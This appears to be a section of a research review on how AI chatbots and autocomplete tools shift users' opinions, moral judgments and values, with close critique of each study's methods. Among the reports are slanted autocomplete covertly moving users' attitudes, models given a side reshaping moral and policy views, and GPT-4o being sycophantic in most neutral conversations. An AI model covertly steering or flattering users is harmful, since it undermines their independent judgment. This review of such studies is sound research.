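Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes a study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which 2,582 people wrote short essays on issues such as standardised testing and the death penalty. Some of them wrote with an AI tool that suggested ways to finish their sentences that favoured one side. In the first of two experiments, these participants' opinions moved towards that side by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and even people who accepted none of the suggestions moved. Reading the same arguments as a list had less effect. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others afterwards. Neither approach reduced the tool's influence, according to the abstract of the preprint, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on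 Societal Issues*.

One possible explanation is that a warning helps people when they have something to argue against. In a conversation, the model's arguments appear in its own messages, where a suspicious participant can answer them, but autocomplete puts the slanted words inside the participant's own sentence. Williams-Ceci and colleagues did not set out to identify the mechanism, but they mention the idea that people infer their opinions from what they have just written. If this is roughly right, researchers should be particularly careful with aids in which the model drafts the respondent's view, such as the values cards of Klingefjord and colleagues, because a warning at the start might do little to protect people from a summary that they then adopt as their own.

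Labels that only identify the author seem to have little effect on how persuasive a written argument is. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written texts about lesser-known policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model had written the text, told another that a human policy expert had, and told a third nothing about the author. On average the texts moved support by 9.7 points, with no significant difference between the groups, although 92% of those given a label believed it. The word "expert" may have offset some of the distrust that a plainer AI label would cause. The researchers had also corrected factual errors in the texts, so people had less reason to be wary of them.

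In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), labels on posts with AI-generated images lowered belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. This needn't contradict the result for texts. A photograph is no longer evidence that something happened if a machine made it up, but the quality of an argument about student athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it.

In a reflection aid, telling respondents that they are talking to an AI is honest but probably won't change their answers. A warning about slant may reduce the model's influence in a conversation by only about a quarter to a half. People can also recognise persuasion and still be moved by it. Participants in Velez and colleagues' open conversation were much more likely than those in a control chat to say the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, but it still shifted their votes by 21 points.

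### What a directed model cannot show about a neutral one

Most of these experiments compared a persuasive conversation with one on an unrelated subject. The difference between the groups therefore includes the effects of new facts, several minutes of thought about the issue, one-sided evidence, and pressure from a model that never concedes. A neutral aid would keep the first two and try to remove the other two. Costello and colleagues had no group that received a balanced account of the evidence, so we can't tell from their experiment how many believers would have changed their minds without a model trying to persuade them.

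Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test that comes closer. Before the main experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to present social media positively to half of them and to give the rest a balanced view of the pros and cons. The positive version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations relative to the balanced one. Because both groups discussed the same subject, this difference isolates the effect of the slant. But there was no third group that talked about something else, so the test can't show how far the balanced conversation moved people, or in which direction.

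An average shift is also a poor measure of a neutral aid. If a model is told to move people towards a position, researchers can count any movement towards it as an effect. But suppose a neutral discussion of basic income leads a fifth of respondents to move from support to opposition and another fifth to move the other way. The average would not change, although two in five people had changed their answer. Researchers would have to look at individual changes and separate them from random switching.

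The error rates may not apply to models with neutral instructions either. GPT-4o became less accurate when it was told to persuade people with information, and it might make fewer errors if it weren't told to argue for a side. Trials with neutral instructions have found smaller shifts in opinion. But the experiments with directed models suggest how a neutral model could still bias respondents. If people respond to the number of claims and rarely notice which are false, a model that gives twelve arguments for a policy and five against it could move respondents towards the policy without being told to.

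### How long the changes last

The table gives the retention that these studies measured, from the shortest interval to the longest.

| Interval | Study | Subject | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | Costello and colleagues | A conspiracy theory the participant believed | No detectable loss |
| 3 weeks | Velez and colleagues, test of slant | Social media | 60% (0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations) |
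| 1 month | Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | British political issues | 36% and 42% in two sets of conversations |
| 2 months | Costello and colleagues | A conspiracy theory the participant believed | No detectable loss |
| About 4.5 months | Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | Donations to Save the Children | No detectable effect remaining |
| 10 months (median) | Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, AI | British policy proposals | 14% (12.9 to 1.9 points) |
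| 10 months (median) | Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, human persuaders | British policy proposals | 5% (7.3 to 0.4 points, not distinguishable from zero) |

These figures don't form a single forgetting curve, because the studies used different topics, models and participants. The clearest contrast is between conspiracy theories and political opinions. A believer whose main evidence has been refuted may have no reason to return to the theory, while someone who has just changed their mind about a tax will soon hear the other side from the news or their family. This explanation is a guess that none of the studies tested.

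If a changed answer lasts for months, that is evidence against the explanation that the person agreed with the chatbot only to be polite or to please the researchers, because they would have little reason to give the same answer later with no chatbot there. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues make this point about their ten-month result, and it seems right. Some people may remember their earlier answer and repeat it to be consistent, but this is more plausible after ten days than after ten months.

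Costello and colleagues take the effect's persistence after two months as a sign that participants seriously considered the arguments, because psychologists have found that careful thought tends to produce more lasting changes than superficial cues do. This is some evidence of reflection, but beliefs can last for other reasons, and people can also think carefully about a one-sided selection of facts. Better evidence that participants reflected is that the facts were accurate and that the model did not talk people out of believing in true conspiracies.

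The social media test shows that persuasion can last too. The researchers had assigned people to the two groups at random, so the groups should have reached about the same average view on reflection. Three weeks later, 60% of the original gap between them remained, because one group's chatbot had received an instruction that the other's had not. At least one group still differed from the view it would have reached on reflection, yet a follow-up survey that measured only whether opinions had lasted would have counted this as a success.

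A change of opinion can also fade without having been shallow. Someone might learn that foreign aid is about 1% of the federal budget, decide that this is not too much, and forget the figure within a year. They would then probably return to their old answer, even though their new one was better informed.

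## Experiments with models told to change moral judgments

When a model changes a person's moral judgment, researchers usually can't say whether the new judgment is better. They can check a belief about the size of the foreign aid budget against the actual figure, but they have no such check for whether it is right to kill one person to save five. Several teams have therefore had models argue in opposite directions and compared the judgments people reached.

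### Contradictory advice from ChatGPT

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT in December 2022, two weeks after its release, whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. They worded the question in several ways. Some of the answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it. The researchers kept three answers of each kind and showed each participant one of them with one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger into its path.

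In both versions, participants who read advice in favour of the sacrifice approved of it more often than those who read advice against it. In the bridge version, the advice reversed the majority view. Attributing the advice to ChatGPT rather than to a human moral advisor made little difference.

Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have given the same answer without the advice. But the answers they thought they would have given also differed depending on which advice they had read. Researchers therefore have to collect unaided answers beforehand, or from a comparable group that received no aid, because asking for them at the end doesn't recover them.

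Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could correctly identify both the advisor and the advice, so the effect among all respondents was probably smaller. They also had no group without advice. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) included such a group in a study in Japan. About half of the people who received no advice approved of pulling the switch, and advice from GPT-4 moved that share in both directions. Only 22.5% approved of pushing the stranger, and advice had no detectable effect on that judgment. Ikeda suggests that judgments based on strong negative emotion are harder to influence.

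Both experiments used a short fixed text, in effect a one-sided briefing, and neither followed participants beyond the session.

### Separating two moral tendencies

Someone who says it is wrong to push the stranger may feel strongly about killing, or may not care much about saving the most lives. A yes-or-no answer doesn't show which. Psychologists try to separate the two with *process dissociation*, a method borrowed from memory research that presents each dilemma in two versions.

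Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020), in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, compare two versions of a case in which a driver can avoid hitting a young mother and her child only by swerving. In the first, the car would then hit an old woman. A rule against harming people forbids swerving, but the principle of saving the most lives favours it, so the two principles conflict. In the second, the car would hit a group of children, and both principles forbid swerving.

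The method assumes that a person judges by outcomes with probability U (for utilitarian). When they don't, they reject the harmful act as such with probability D (for deontological, the view that some acts are wrong even if they have the best results). If both principles forbid the act, the person can reject it in either way:

P(unacceptable | both forbid) = U + (1 − U) × D

If the principles conflict, judging by outcomes leads the person to accept the act, so only the objection to harm can make them reject it:

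P(unacceptable | conflict) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives U, and dividing the second by (1 − U) gives D:

U = P(unacceptable | both forbid) − P(unacceptable | conflict)

D = P(unacceptable | conflict) / (1 − U)

Suppose someone rejects eight of ten acts that both principles forbid, and five of ten when the principles conflict. Then U = 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, and D = 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.71. If a conversation leads them to reject one more act of each sort, U stays at 0.30 and D rises to 0.86. If they instead accept one more act when the principles conflict, U rises to 0.40 and D falls to 0.67. With ten dilemmas of each sort, one changed answer can visibly change the scores, so they are more useful for comparing groups than for describing individuals.

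A high score doesn't show that a person believes in the corresponding principle. Ludwig and colleagues note that D may reflect an emotional aversion to harmful acts as well as deliberate use of moral rules. *Social class and moral judgment*, which also uses the method, recommends the plainer names "outcome-maximization" and "harm rejection" for the two tendencies. Doubts about the story can also change the scores. Someone who comes to suspect that swerving wouldn't save the mother may reject one more act in the conflict set. That would lower U to 0.20 and raise D to 0.75, even though their principles hadn't changed.

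### One model for rules, one for consequences

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, used this method to measure the effects of two versions of GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued from consequences. In the first study, participants judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, each discussed every dilemma with one of the models, assigned at random, before judging again. These discussions took about 49 exchanges per person. Two weeks after that, participants judged the same dilemmas alone again. The researchers recruited 160 people, of whom 34 did not complete all three sessions, and analysed data from 124.

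The table gives the average scores, which Lyu and colleagues put on a scale where the overall average is about zero.

| Group and score | Before | With the model | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules model, D | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Consequences model, D | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Rules model, U | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Consequences model, U | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The groups started out almost the same. Immediately after the conversations, the rules group was 0.90 standard deviations higher on D, and the consequences group was 0.98 standard deviations higher on U. With a gap of 0.90, the average member of the higher-scoring group scores above about 82% of the other group.

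Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73 standard deviations. In the units of the table, about 58% of the gap in D and 82% of the gap in U remained. Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight, which is fair for U, but the gap in D had shrunk by about two-fifths. Both percentages are higher than the 36–42% retained after conversations about British politics, but that was measured after a month.

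Lyu and colleagues conclude that participants internalised the arguments. The follow-up doesn't fully establish this because it used the same 20 dilemmas. Some participants may have applied a principle they had adopted, while others may have remembered their earlier decisions. New dilemmas would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

The first study also had no neutral group, so it shows how far apart the two models moved people's answers but not how far either moved them from where a balanced discussion would have left them. Discussing 20 dilemmas at length could change people's answers whichever side the model takes. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. Part of the rise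 in D in the rules group might therefore have happened with any discussion partner. D did not rise in the consequences group, but that group's model may have counteracted the effect.

A master's thesis by Sheen (2025), *Durable attitude change using active processing*, has a better comparison group for this purpose. A GPT-3.5 chatbot argued to Americans that buying and selling kidneys should be legal, while a control group wrote a paragraph explaining their own view. Writing did not change the control group's average. The chatbot raised support by a little over half a point on a nine-point scale, and arguments from duty did about as well as arguments from overall welfare. The chatbot groups still differed from the control group after one week, but the difference was no longer detectable after seven or eighteen weeks. Sheen describes the change as lasting eighteen weeks because the chatbot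 groups, taken together, were still above their starting point. Comparing them with the control group is a fairer test, and by that test the effect may have disappeared within seven weeks.

### From dilemmas to policies

In their second study, Lyu and colleagues tested whether the conversations affected views on subjects the models had never raised. They assigned 274 Americans to the rules model, the consequences model or a control group that judged the dilemmas alone. Compared with the control group, people who talked to the rules model scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on D and 0.75 lower on U. The consequences model raised U by 0.67 and had no significant effect on D.

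Everyone then rated their agreement with 11 proposed policies, and their willingness to vote for them, on seven-point scales. Lyu and colleagues estimated *indirect effects*, which combine a model's effect on a moral score with the relationship between that score and people's views of the policy. The rules model lowered agreement with ten of the policies, and willingness to vote for all 11, through higher D. The estimated drop in agreement was 0.52 points for a right to abortion, 0.44 for mandatory vaccination and 0.22 for legal assisted dying. The consequences model had no significant indirect effect through U on any policy.

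The drops in support don't follow party lines. The rules model reduced support for abortion rights and gun restrictions, but also for government surveillance and the torture of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues think that people with a stronger aversion to doing wrong become reluctant to approve any new policy that might violate a moral value, and so prefer the status quo. Alternatively, people who have just called one act after another unacceptable may simply keep saying no. All 11 policies were proposals for something new, so saying no always meant rejecting change. Including some proposals to abolish existing policies would have helped to separate the two explanations.

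The estimates also cover only the influence that passes through D. The rules model lowered U as well, which may have affected support for assisted dying in other ways, so the drop of 0.22 is not the total change in support. The researchers randomised the models but not the moral scores, so something else about people with a high D could explain part of the relationship between D and policy views.

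Still, if a discussion of moral dilemmas can change answers about vaccination a few minutes later, an aid for one question may affect answers to the rest of the questionnaire. Researchers who want unaided answers to the other questions should ask them first.

### Five minutes with a chatbot

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports a smaller experiment with 53 participants in Hong Kong, 47 of whom returned for the follow-up. Each participant read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, or a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. For each scenario, they rated how immoral the behaviour was from 1 to 9, talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated it again. The conversation was about the scenario in four cases and about a neutral topic in the other four.

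The chatbot tried to make participants more lenient if their first rating was above 5 and stricter if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot chose a direction at random.

Ratings moved in the intended directions. Among the 26 participants with data for the stricter condition, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and was 4.67 two weeks later. In the lenient condition, which covers all 47 who returned, the average fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. The control average hardly changed, going from 5.58 to 5.55 and then 5.38. The researchers conclude that the effects lasted two weeks and grew stronger.

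The main weakness of this experiment is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where they would also have tended to move by chance. Suppose someone's settled view of a scenario is a 6, but on any given day they are equally likely to answer 4 or 8. Even if the chatbot has no effect, their second answer will be 6 on average. So if they first answer 8 and the chatbot argues for leniency, it will appear to have lowered their rating by an average of 2 points, and if they first answer 4 and it argues for strictness, it will appear to have raised their rating by the same amount. This effect is called *regression to the mean*. The average control rating would not reveal it, because falls from high starting points and rises from low ones cancel out.

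The researchers address this in their supplementary analyses by splitting the control ratings at the midpoint, so that high ratings are compared with high ratings and low with low. Immediately after the conversations, the chatbot's effect was still significant in both directions (p = 0.045 for leniency and p = 0.008 for strictness), and neither set of control ratings had changed significantly. This is a good answer for the immediate effect, although the leniency result is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

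The case against regression to the mean is less convincing for the follow-up. Between the second rating and the third, two weeks later, the high control ratings also fell significantly, while those in the lenient condition held steady. The researchers take this as evidence that persuasion lasted independently of regression to the mean. But if the control ratings fell and the others did not, the difference between them shrank. The researchers do not report the comparison that matters, which is between the first rating and the third, with controls matched on their starting point. Regression to the mean could easily take two weeks to appear, because people remember their first answer after five minutes but have probably forgotten it by the follow-up. It might also explain why the effect seemed to grow.

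Participants also rated how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved, but the chatbot had little consistent effect on these ratings. A modest overall shift immediately after the conversation had disappeared two weeks later. When the researchers looked at the two directions separately, the only significant change was an increase in punishment at the follow-up in the stricter condition. They note that their instructions to the chatbot mentioned immorality but not punishment, which may fully explain the weak result. Still, the weak result is a little worrying because the punishment ratings were less exposed to regression to the mean than the immorality ratings, which determined which way the chatbot pushed.

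The experiment gives reasonable evidence that a five-minute conversation can shift a moral rating immediately, and much weaker evidence that the shift lasts. Choosing the chatbot's direction at random, regardless of the person's first rating, would fix the design. Lyu and colleagues did assign their models at random, so chance variation should have affected both of their groups equally.

### What opposed models show

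Lyu and colleagues' first study shows more clearly than Velez and colleagues' social media test that an aided answer can be stable without being the person's own reflective judgment. Two randomly assigned groups, which should have had about the same average reflective judgment, still gave considerably different answers two weeks after the conversations. At least one group's answers must therefore have differed from its reflective judgment, and the persistence of the answers doesn't show which one.

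One of the chatbots in the social media test was balanced, which is a reason to trust that group's answers more. Neither of Lyu and colleagues' groups has that advantage. Philosophers have defended both principles for centuries, and fact-checking couldn't show which group was right. The Hong Kong experiment can't support the argument in the same way, because the argument depends on similar people reaching different views, and that experiment's chatbot drew high and low ratings closer together.

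Some people may have no single reflective judgment about such cases and could settle on either answer after good reasoning. If so, the survey result would depend on which model the researchers had chosen, and they could not present it as what the public thinks on reflection.

A better objection is that each model gave only half of the relevant reasons. Reflective judgment requires adequate information, and a person who has heard 20 arguments for keeping to the rules and none for saving more lives lacks that information. A jury that heard only the prosecution would convict more often than one that heard only the defence, but this wouldn't show that trials are useless. On this view, the two groups disagreed because they had heard different arguments, and a model that presented both sides might have led them to similar answers.

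This objection seems right. The experiment doesn't show that a balanced aid would fail, but it does show that researchers can't use the stability of an answer to tell whether the aid was balanced.

Whether hearing the other half would bring people together depends partly on whether they respond to a model's reasons or only to its recommendation. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave 663 people in the UK a model's advice on everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell their uncle a laptop for $200, then finds they could get $300 online. The model always recommended the selfish option. Some participants saw the recommendation with sensible reasons, some saw it with absurd reasons, such as that an underpriced laptop might feel unappreciated, and some saw it with only a neutral restatement of the facts.

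Sensible reasons persuaded people no more than the bare recommendation did. Across those two groups, answers moved about 8 points towards the selfish option on a 100-point scale. Absurd reasons moved them about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether the advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it. *Justification optional*, a follow-up by Krügel's team with 1,269 participants, likewise found that people accepted advice no more readily when it came with reasons, whether the advisor was a human or a chatbot. The researchers suggest that advice may simply offer people an easy way out of a dilemma.

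If people responded like this in longer conversations, supplying the missing reasons might help little, because they would still look for the model's verdict. But both experiments used brief advice, and most people could work out the sensible reasons in Landes and colleagues' study for themselves, such as that an extra $100 would be useful. Lyu and colleagues' participants spent far longer with their models and may have met arguments they had never considered.

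A direct test would have everyone talk to both models, half starting with the rules model and half with the consequences model, and then answer new dilemmas two weeks later. If the two halves gave similar answers, the objection about missing reasons would look strong. If people mostly agreed with the model they talked to last, hearing both sides would not have been enough to remove that model's influence on their answers.

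## Experiments with briefings and neutral discussion partners

A neutral model could give respondents both sides of an argument. In the experiments so far, people have learned roughly as much from such models as from a search engine. Their opinions or priorities have also often shifted in one direction, although the models didn't recommend a position.

### Learning facts

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran the largest trials of learning, reported in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. In the first trial, 1,147 people in the UK rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. They then researched two of the four topics, picked at random, using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model), and rated the statements again.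 The other two topics showed how far ratings drifted without research.

Both groups came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones. Doing research improved people's ability to tell true from false by 0.26 on the statistical model's scale. The difference between chatbot and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for the search users.

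The title's "as effectively" slightly overstates the result. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any difference within 0.05 of zero as negligible, and they cite the fact that the interval covers that whole range as support for their claim. But the interval would have to fit inside the range to show that the two methods are equivalent. The chatbots clearly taught people something, but they could have been moderately better or worse than search.

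Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found much the same in two American survey experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people who had no help. On most measures they did about as well as people who used Google, but they understood the material they had researched better.

Ash, Galletta and Opocher come closest to testing how a chatbot compares with a fixed text. Around the November 2024 election, they gave California voters either a traditional digital voter guide or BallotBot, a chatbot with access to the official guide, to help them answer questions about ballot initiatives. The chatbot users answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident. But they apparently had the tool in front of them while they answered, so they may have been better at finding the information without remembering more of it.

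Tests like these are better evidence of learning than people's own reports. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, a 2025 study of a voting-advice chatbot, participants generally agreed that they had gained understanding. Daily chatbot users had more than twice the odds of reporting a higher gain than people who rarely or never used chatbots, but this may be because they liked chatbots more, not because they learned more.

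Luettgau and colleagues also found that after people researched a political topic, they agreed more with progressive views on it and less with conservative ones. The shift was about as large with a search engine as with a chatbot, so a consistent shift after a conversation is not enough to show that the model was slanted. The facts may have favoured one side, or search results and chatbots may share a slant.

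In a second trial, with 1,711 people, versions of GPT-4o told to persuade or to flatter did not affect factual beliefs detectably differently from the ordinary version. This seems at odds with the experiments on directed models. The results may differ because participants had come to look things up, and because the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, which was the participant's own about half the time.

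### A thinking partner that names no values

The most careful test of a neutral discussion partner so far, by Rahman and colleagues, concerns people's values. In each of three rounds, 200 American adults read a real dilemma from Reddit, wrote at least 30 words of advice to the person facing it, and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. One dilemma was about a better-paid job in another city, when the person's partner liked where they lived. In another, a young man wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law. In the third, a 23-year-old had arranged to move out, although his family relied on his rent and his care for a younger sibling.

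Only the second round involved AI. Three groups of 50 discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing their advice. They could move on after five messages, and conversations lasted at most ten minutes. Each conversation opened with the same scripted question about what was worth weighing, so that participants wouldn't start by revealing which way they leaned. The researchers' instructions to the models didn't name any values. The fourth group read a text of about 350 words that combined material from all three models.

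The questionnaire consisted of short descriptions of people, and participants rated how much each person was like them, from 1 to 6. The descriptions cover four groups of values:

- openness to change (O), such as independence and new experiences
- self-enhancement (E), such as achievement and power
- conservation (C), such as security and tradition
- self-transcendence (T), such as caring for other people and the wider world

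The first two make up *personal focus* and the other two *social focus*. The main score is the difference between them, weighted by the number of items in each group:

score = (4O + 3E) / 7 − (5C + 5T) / 10

A score of zero means that someone gives the two sides equal weight. Suppose a participant averages 4.3 on O, 3.6 on E, 4.1 on C and 4.7 on T. The personal side (O and E) averages 4.0 and the social side (C and T) averages 4.4, so the score is −0.4. If E then rises to 4.3 and nothing else changes, the score rises to −0.1 because the participant has become more interested in success, even though they care no less about others.

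All four groups began slightly on the social side, with averages between −0.29 and −0.47. After the conversations, the three chatbot groups had moved to the personal side. Their scores rose more than those of the group that read the fixed text, by 0.43 points with ChatGPT (an effect size of 0.51), 0.38 with Claude (0.46) and 0.31 with Gemini (0.37). Most of the rise came from self-enhancement ratings, while self-transcendence ratings changed little. The three models' effects did not differ detectably.

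The third round took about six minutes and involved a new dilemma but no AI. By the end of it, the chatbot groups' scores differed from the fixed-text group's by between −0.06 and 0.08 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The gap closed because the chatbot groups' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points and the fixed-text group's rose by another 0.11. All the groups ended a little closer to the personal side than they had started, perhaps because they had by then thought about three such dilemmas.

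The conversations may also have made people more similar in how strongly they ranked some values above others. In the third round, people in the chatbot groups differed less from one another on this measure, while differences in the fixed-text group had grown. However, Rahman and colleagues found no sign that the rankings themselves had become more alike, and the result is hard to interpret until someone replicates it.

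### What caused the shift

The control group also read AI-written text, so the researchers describe the comparison as isolating the effect of the interaction. But the conversation groups spent 12.4 to 13.7 minutes on the second round, while the control group spent 9.1. The researchers acknowledge that some of the shift may have come from the extra time spent thinking about the dilemma.

The content probably also differed, because the fixed text only restated considerations already in the dilemma, while ChatGPT could raise new ones. For example, ChatGPT might have mentioned that turning down a promotion can breed resentment, a point the fixed-text group would not have seen. A fairer comparison would show each person in the control group a transcript of another person's conversation about the same dilemma, which would keep the content but remove the interaction.

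Rahman and colleagues think the direction of the shift may reflect the models' own values. Earlier studies found that commercial models tend to express the priorities of rich Western countries, which put more weight on autonomy and achievement. Their explanation is plausible and fits the close agreement among three companies' models, but they did not count how often the models raised personal and social considerations. The agreement would also fit a simpler explanation, that people start with the dutiful answer and, after a few more minutes of thought, accept that the person's own ambitions matter too. It would help to compare these results with those of another group who wrote out their reasons alone for the same length of time.

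The researchers recorded how participants worded their advice but not whether they recommended the personal or the social option. We therefore don't know whether the shift changed what people advised, such as whether more of them told the young man to take the sports scholarship. People reused words and ideas from their own conversation more than from another participant's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma, so the conversation did influence their reasoning.

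On average, participants rated the chatbot favourably on all seven measures, including the quality of its replies, its likeability and how far they trusted it. Together, these ratings accounted for 7.5% of the variation in how far people's scores moved, which was not statistically significant. With 150 people and a short questionnaire, the study could have missed a modest relationship. Even so, researchers will probably learn little about whether a model influenced respondents by asking them at the end whether it seemed fair and helpful.

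### Opinions that moved without an argument for one side

Two other experiments measured opinions on a political question, and each included models with a side and a model without one.

In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 Americans each discussed defence spending with one of three chatbots for at least six messages. The researchers instructed two of the chatbots to "persuasively convince" the user to cut or to raise the budget, which makes them directed models, although the paper presents them as framing the subject in terms of values, in contrast to the overt persuasion of earlier work. They instructed the third to stay neutral, avoid persuading and ask balanced questions.

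*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) studied 616 people in the UK, most of whom talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. In two groups, the researchers gave the model one of these positions and told it to keep to that position "if tenable", but did not tell it to persuade anyone. In a third group, they gave it the topic but no position, and asked it to keep the conversation going. A control group recorded their views in a short audio message.

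The table gives the average change in each group. The figures for Wise and colleagues are before-and-after changes, and those for Frantzi and colleagues are differences from the control group.

| Study and scale | Model given one side | Model given no side | Model given the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise and colleagues, 1–8 (higher means more defence spending) | −0.44 (cut spending) | −0.25 | +0.18 (raise spending) |
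| Frantzi and colleagues, 0–10 (higher means feminism has gone too far) | −0.96 (not far enough) | −0.37 | +0.38 (too far) |

In both experiments, the average moved when the model was neutral, and it moved in the same direction as with one of the models that took a side.

The defence result is weak evidence. The change in the neutral group was not significant after Wise and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. They also had no group that discussed an unrelated topic, whereas Hewitt and colleagues included a group that talked about travel in their policy experiment. The figures also seem to contain an error. According to the breakdown by political group, 24 people in the neutral group raised their rating and 17 lowered it, yet the average fell by a quarter of a point. For that to happen, the 17 would have had to lower their ratings by more than three points on average, which doesn't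 fit the reported spread of the changes.

One conservative participant lowered their rating from 7 to 5 after the neutral conversation, explaining that education and public health were important to consider. Many others in that group also weighed the military against schools and healthcare, so the chatbot had probably raised the comparison often. It is fair to ask what else the money could buy, and also what would happen if an ally were attacked, but a conversation that dwells on the first question will tend to make cuts look attractive. Some conservative men argued angrily with the neutral chatbot, which the researchers attributed to its refusal to take their side.

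The voice study is stronger because it had a control group that also thought about the question. People who began further towards "too far" moved more in the conversation without an assigned position. The average effect was still small, about 0.14 standard deviations of people's starting opinions, which is close to the average bound of 0.13 that de Quidt and colleagues estimated for demand effects. Some participants may also have felt that "not far enough" was the more respectable answer after a discussion about equality. Frantzi and colleagues measured opinions on only one topic, and only immediately after the conversation.

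The researchers also checked whether flattery might explain the changes in opinion. A second AI model coded the transcripts and judged that GPT-4o had been sycophantic (excessively agreeable) in 98% of the conversations in which it had no assigned position. Sycophancy was not associated with changes in opinion, but an association is hard to detect when almost every conversation is sycophantic. In 73% of these conversations, GPT-4o introduced facts, examples or talking points that the participant had not mentioned, even though it had no assigned position.

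### What a neutral prompt secures

Telling a model to withhold its verdict reduces its influence. In the voice study, a model with no assigned position moved people less than half as far towards "not far enough" as a model assigned that position. A neutral prompt also keeps respondents from copying the model's recommendation, which matters if people often defer to advice in the way Landes and colleagues found.

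Models can still shift people's views in a particular direction without giving a verdict. Rahman and colleagues banned recommendations and advocacy, and people's priorities still moved the same way with all three models. We can't tell from the voice study whether a stricter prompt would have helped, because the researchers gave GPT-4o no position to argue but never asked it to be balanced.

Even a fair conversation can move the average, so such movement is not necessarily bias. In the voice study, the models with opposite positions moved people by −0.96 and +0.38. The midpoint is −0.29, close to the −0.37 in the conversation without a position. This rough comparison suggests that a model arguing both cases in turn might have left people in about the same place. On this reading, GPT-4o did not lean much, and the case for "not far enough" was more convincing to more people.

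It is unclear whether the case was better or the model only argued it better. When GPT-4o had to argue that feminism had gone too far, it hedged in 89% of conversations and addressed the opening reasons of only about a quarter of the people who disagreed. When it defended the opposite position, it addressed the reasons of 83% of those who disagreed. Frantzi and colleagues suggest that the model argues more coherently for positions close to its own leanings, but they also allow that there may be fewer good arguments that feminism has gone too far.

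It is a serious problem if a discussion partner meant to present both sides argues one more forcefully than the other. A researcher could count six arguments for each side, find them all accurate, and still miss the difference. People who hold each view are more likely to notice it, so researchers who have sample conversations reviewed should include them as reviewers and ask whether the model argued their side as well as they would have.

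### A fixed text or a conversation

When models are told to persuade, conversation moves opinion more than a short text does, but there is much less evidence about neutral models. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, conversation moved reported values more than a fixed text did. BallotBot helped voters answer detailed questions. None of the experiments here compared people who read a balanced, model-written briefing on a policy question with people who had a neutral conversation about it and people who did neither.

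A briefing has a practical advantage for research because all participants assigned to it receive the same text, although some may only skim it. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains that random assignment to a chatbot identifies the effect of being assigned to it, but that the effect of what the chatbot talked about is harder to establish. In the paper's hypothetical example, researchers assign a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll to the same uncivil chatbot. The two will have very different conversations, and the traits that shape those conversations may also affect their opinions afterwards.

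The same problem affects research on why some conversations teach more than others. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) concludes that people's engagement and political efficacy (their confidence that they can understand and influence politics) matter more than the model's explanations. But people choose how much to engage, and those who enjoy politics might have learned just as much from a leaflet. The finding therefore doesn't show that conversation teaches more than text, even though conversation involves more participation.

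The main advantage of a conversation over a briefing is that it can address a respondent's particular mistake. Someone who already knows how small the foreign aid budget is doesn't need a briefing to tell them the figure, but may be wrong about something the briefing leaves out. A sensible compromise would be to give everyone the same reviewed text and then let them ask questions about it to a model instructed to answer only from approved sources. The model's answers could still emphasise some parts over others, but critics could check much of its material before the survey began.

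### When to ask the question

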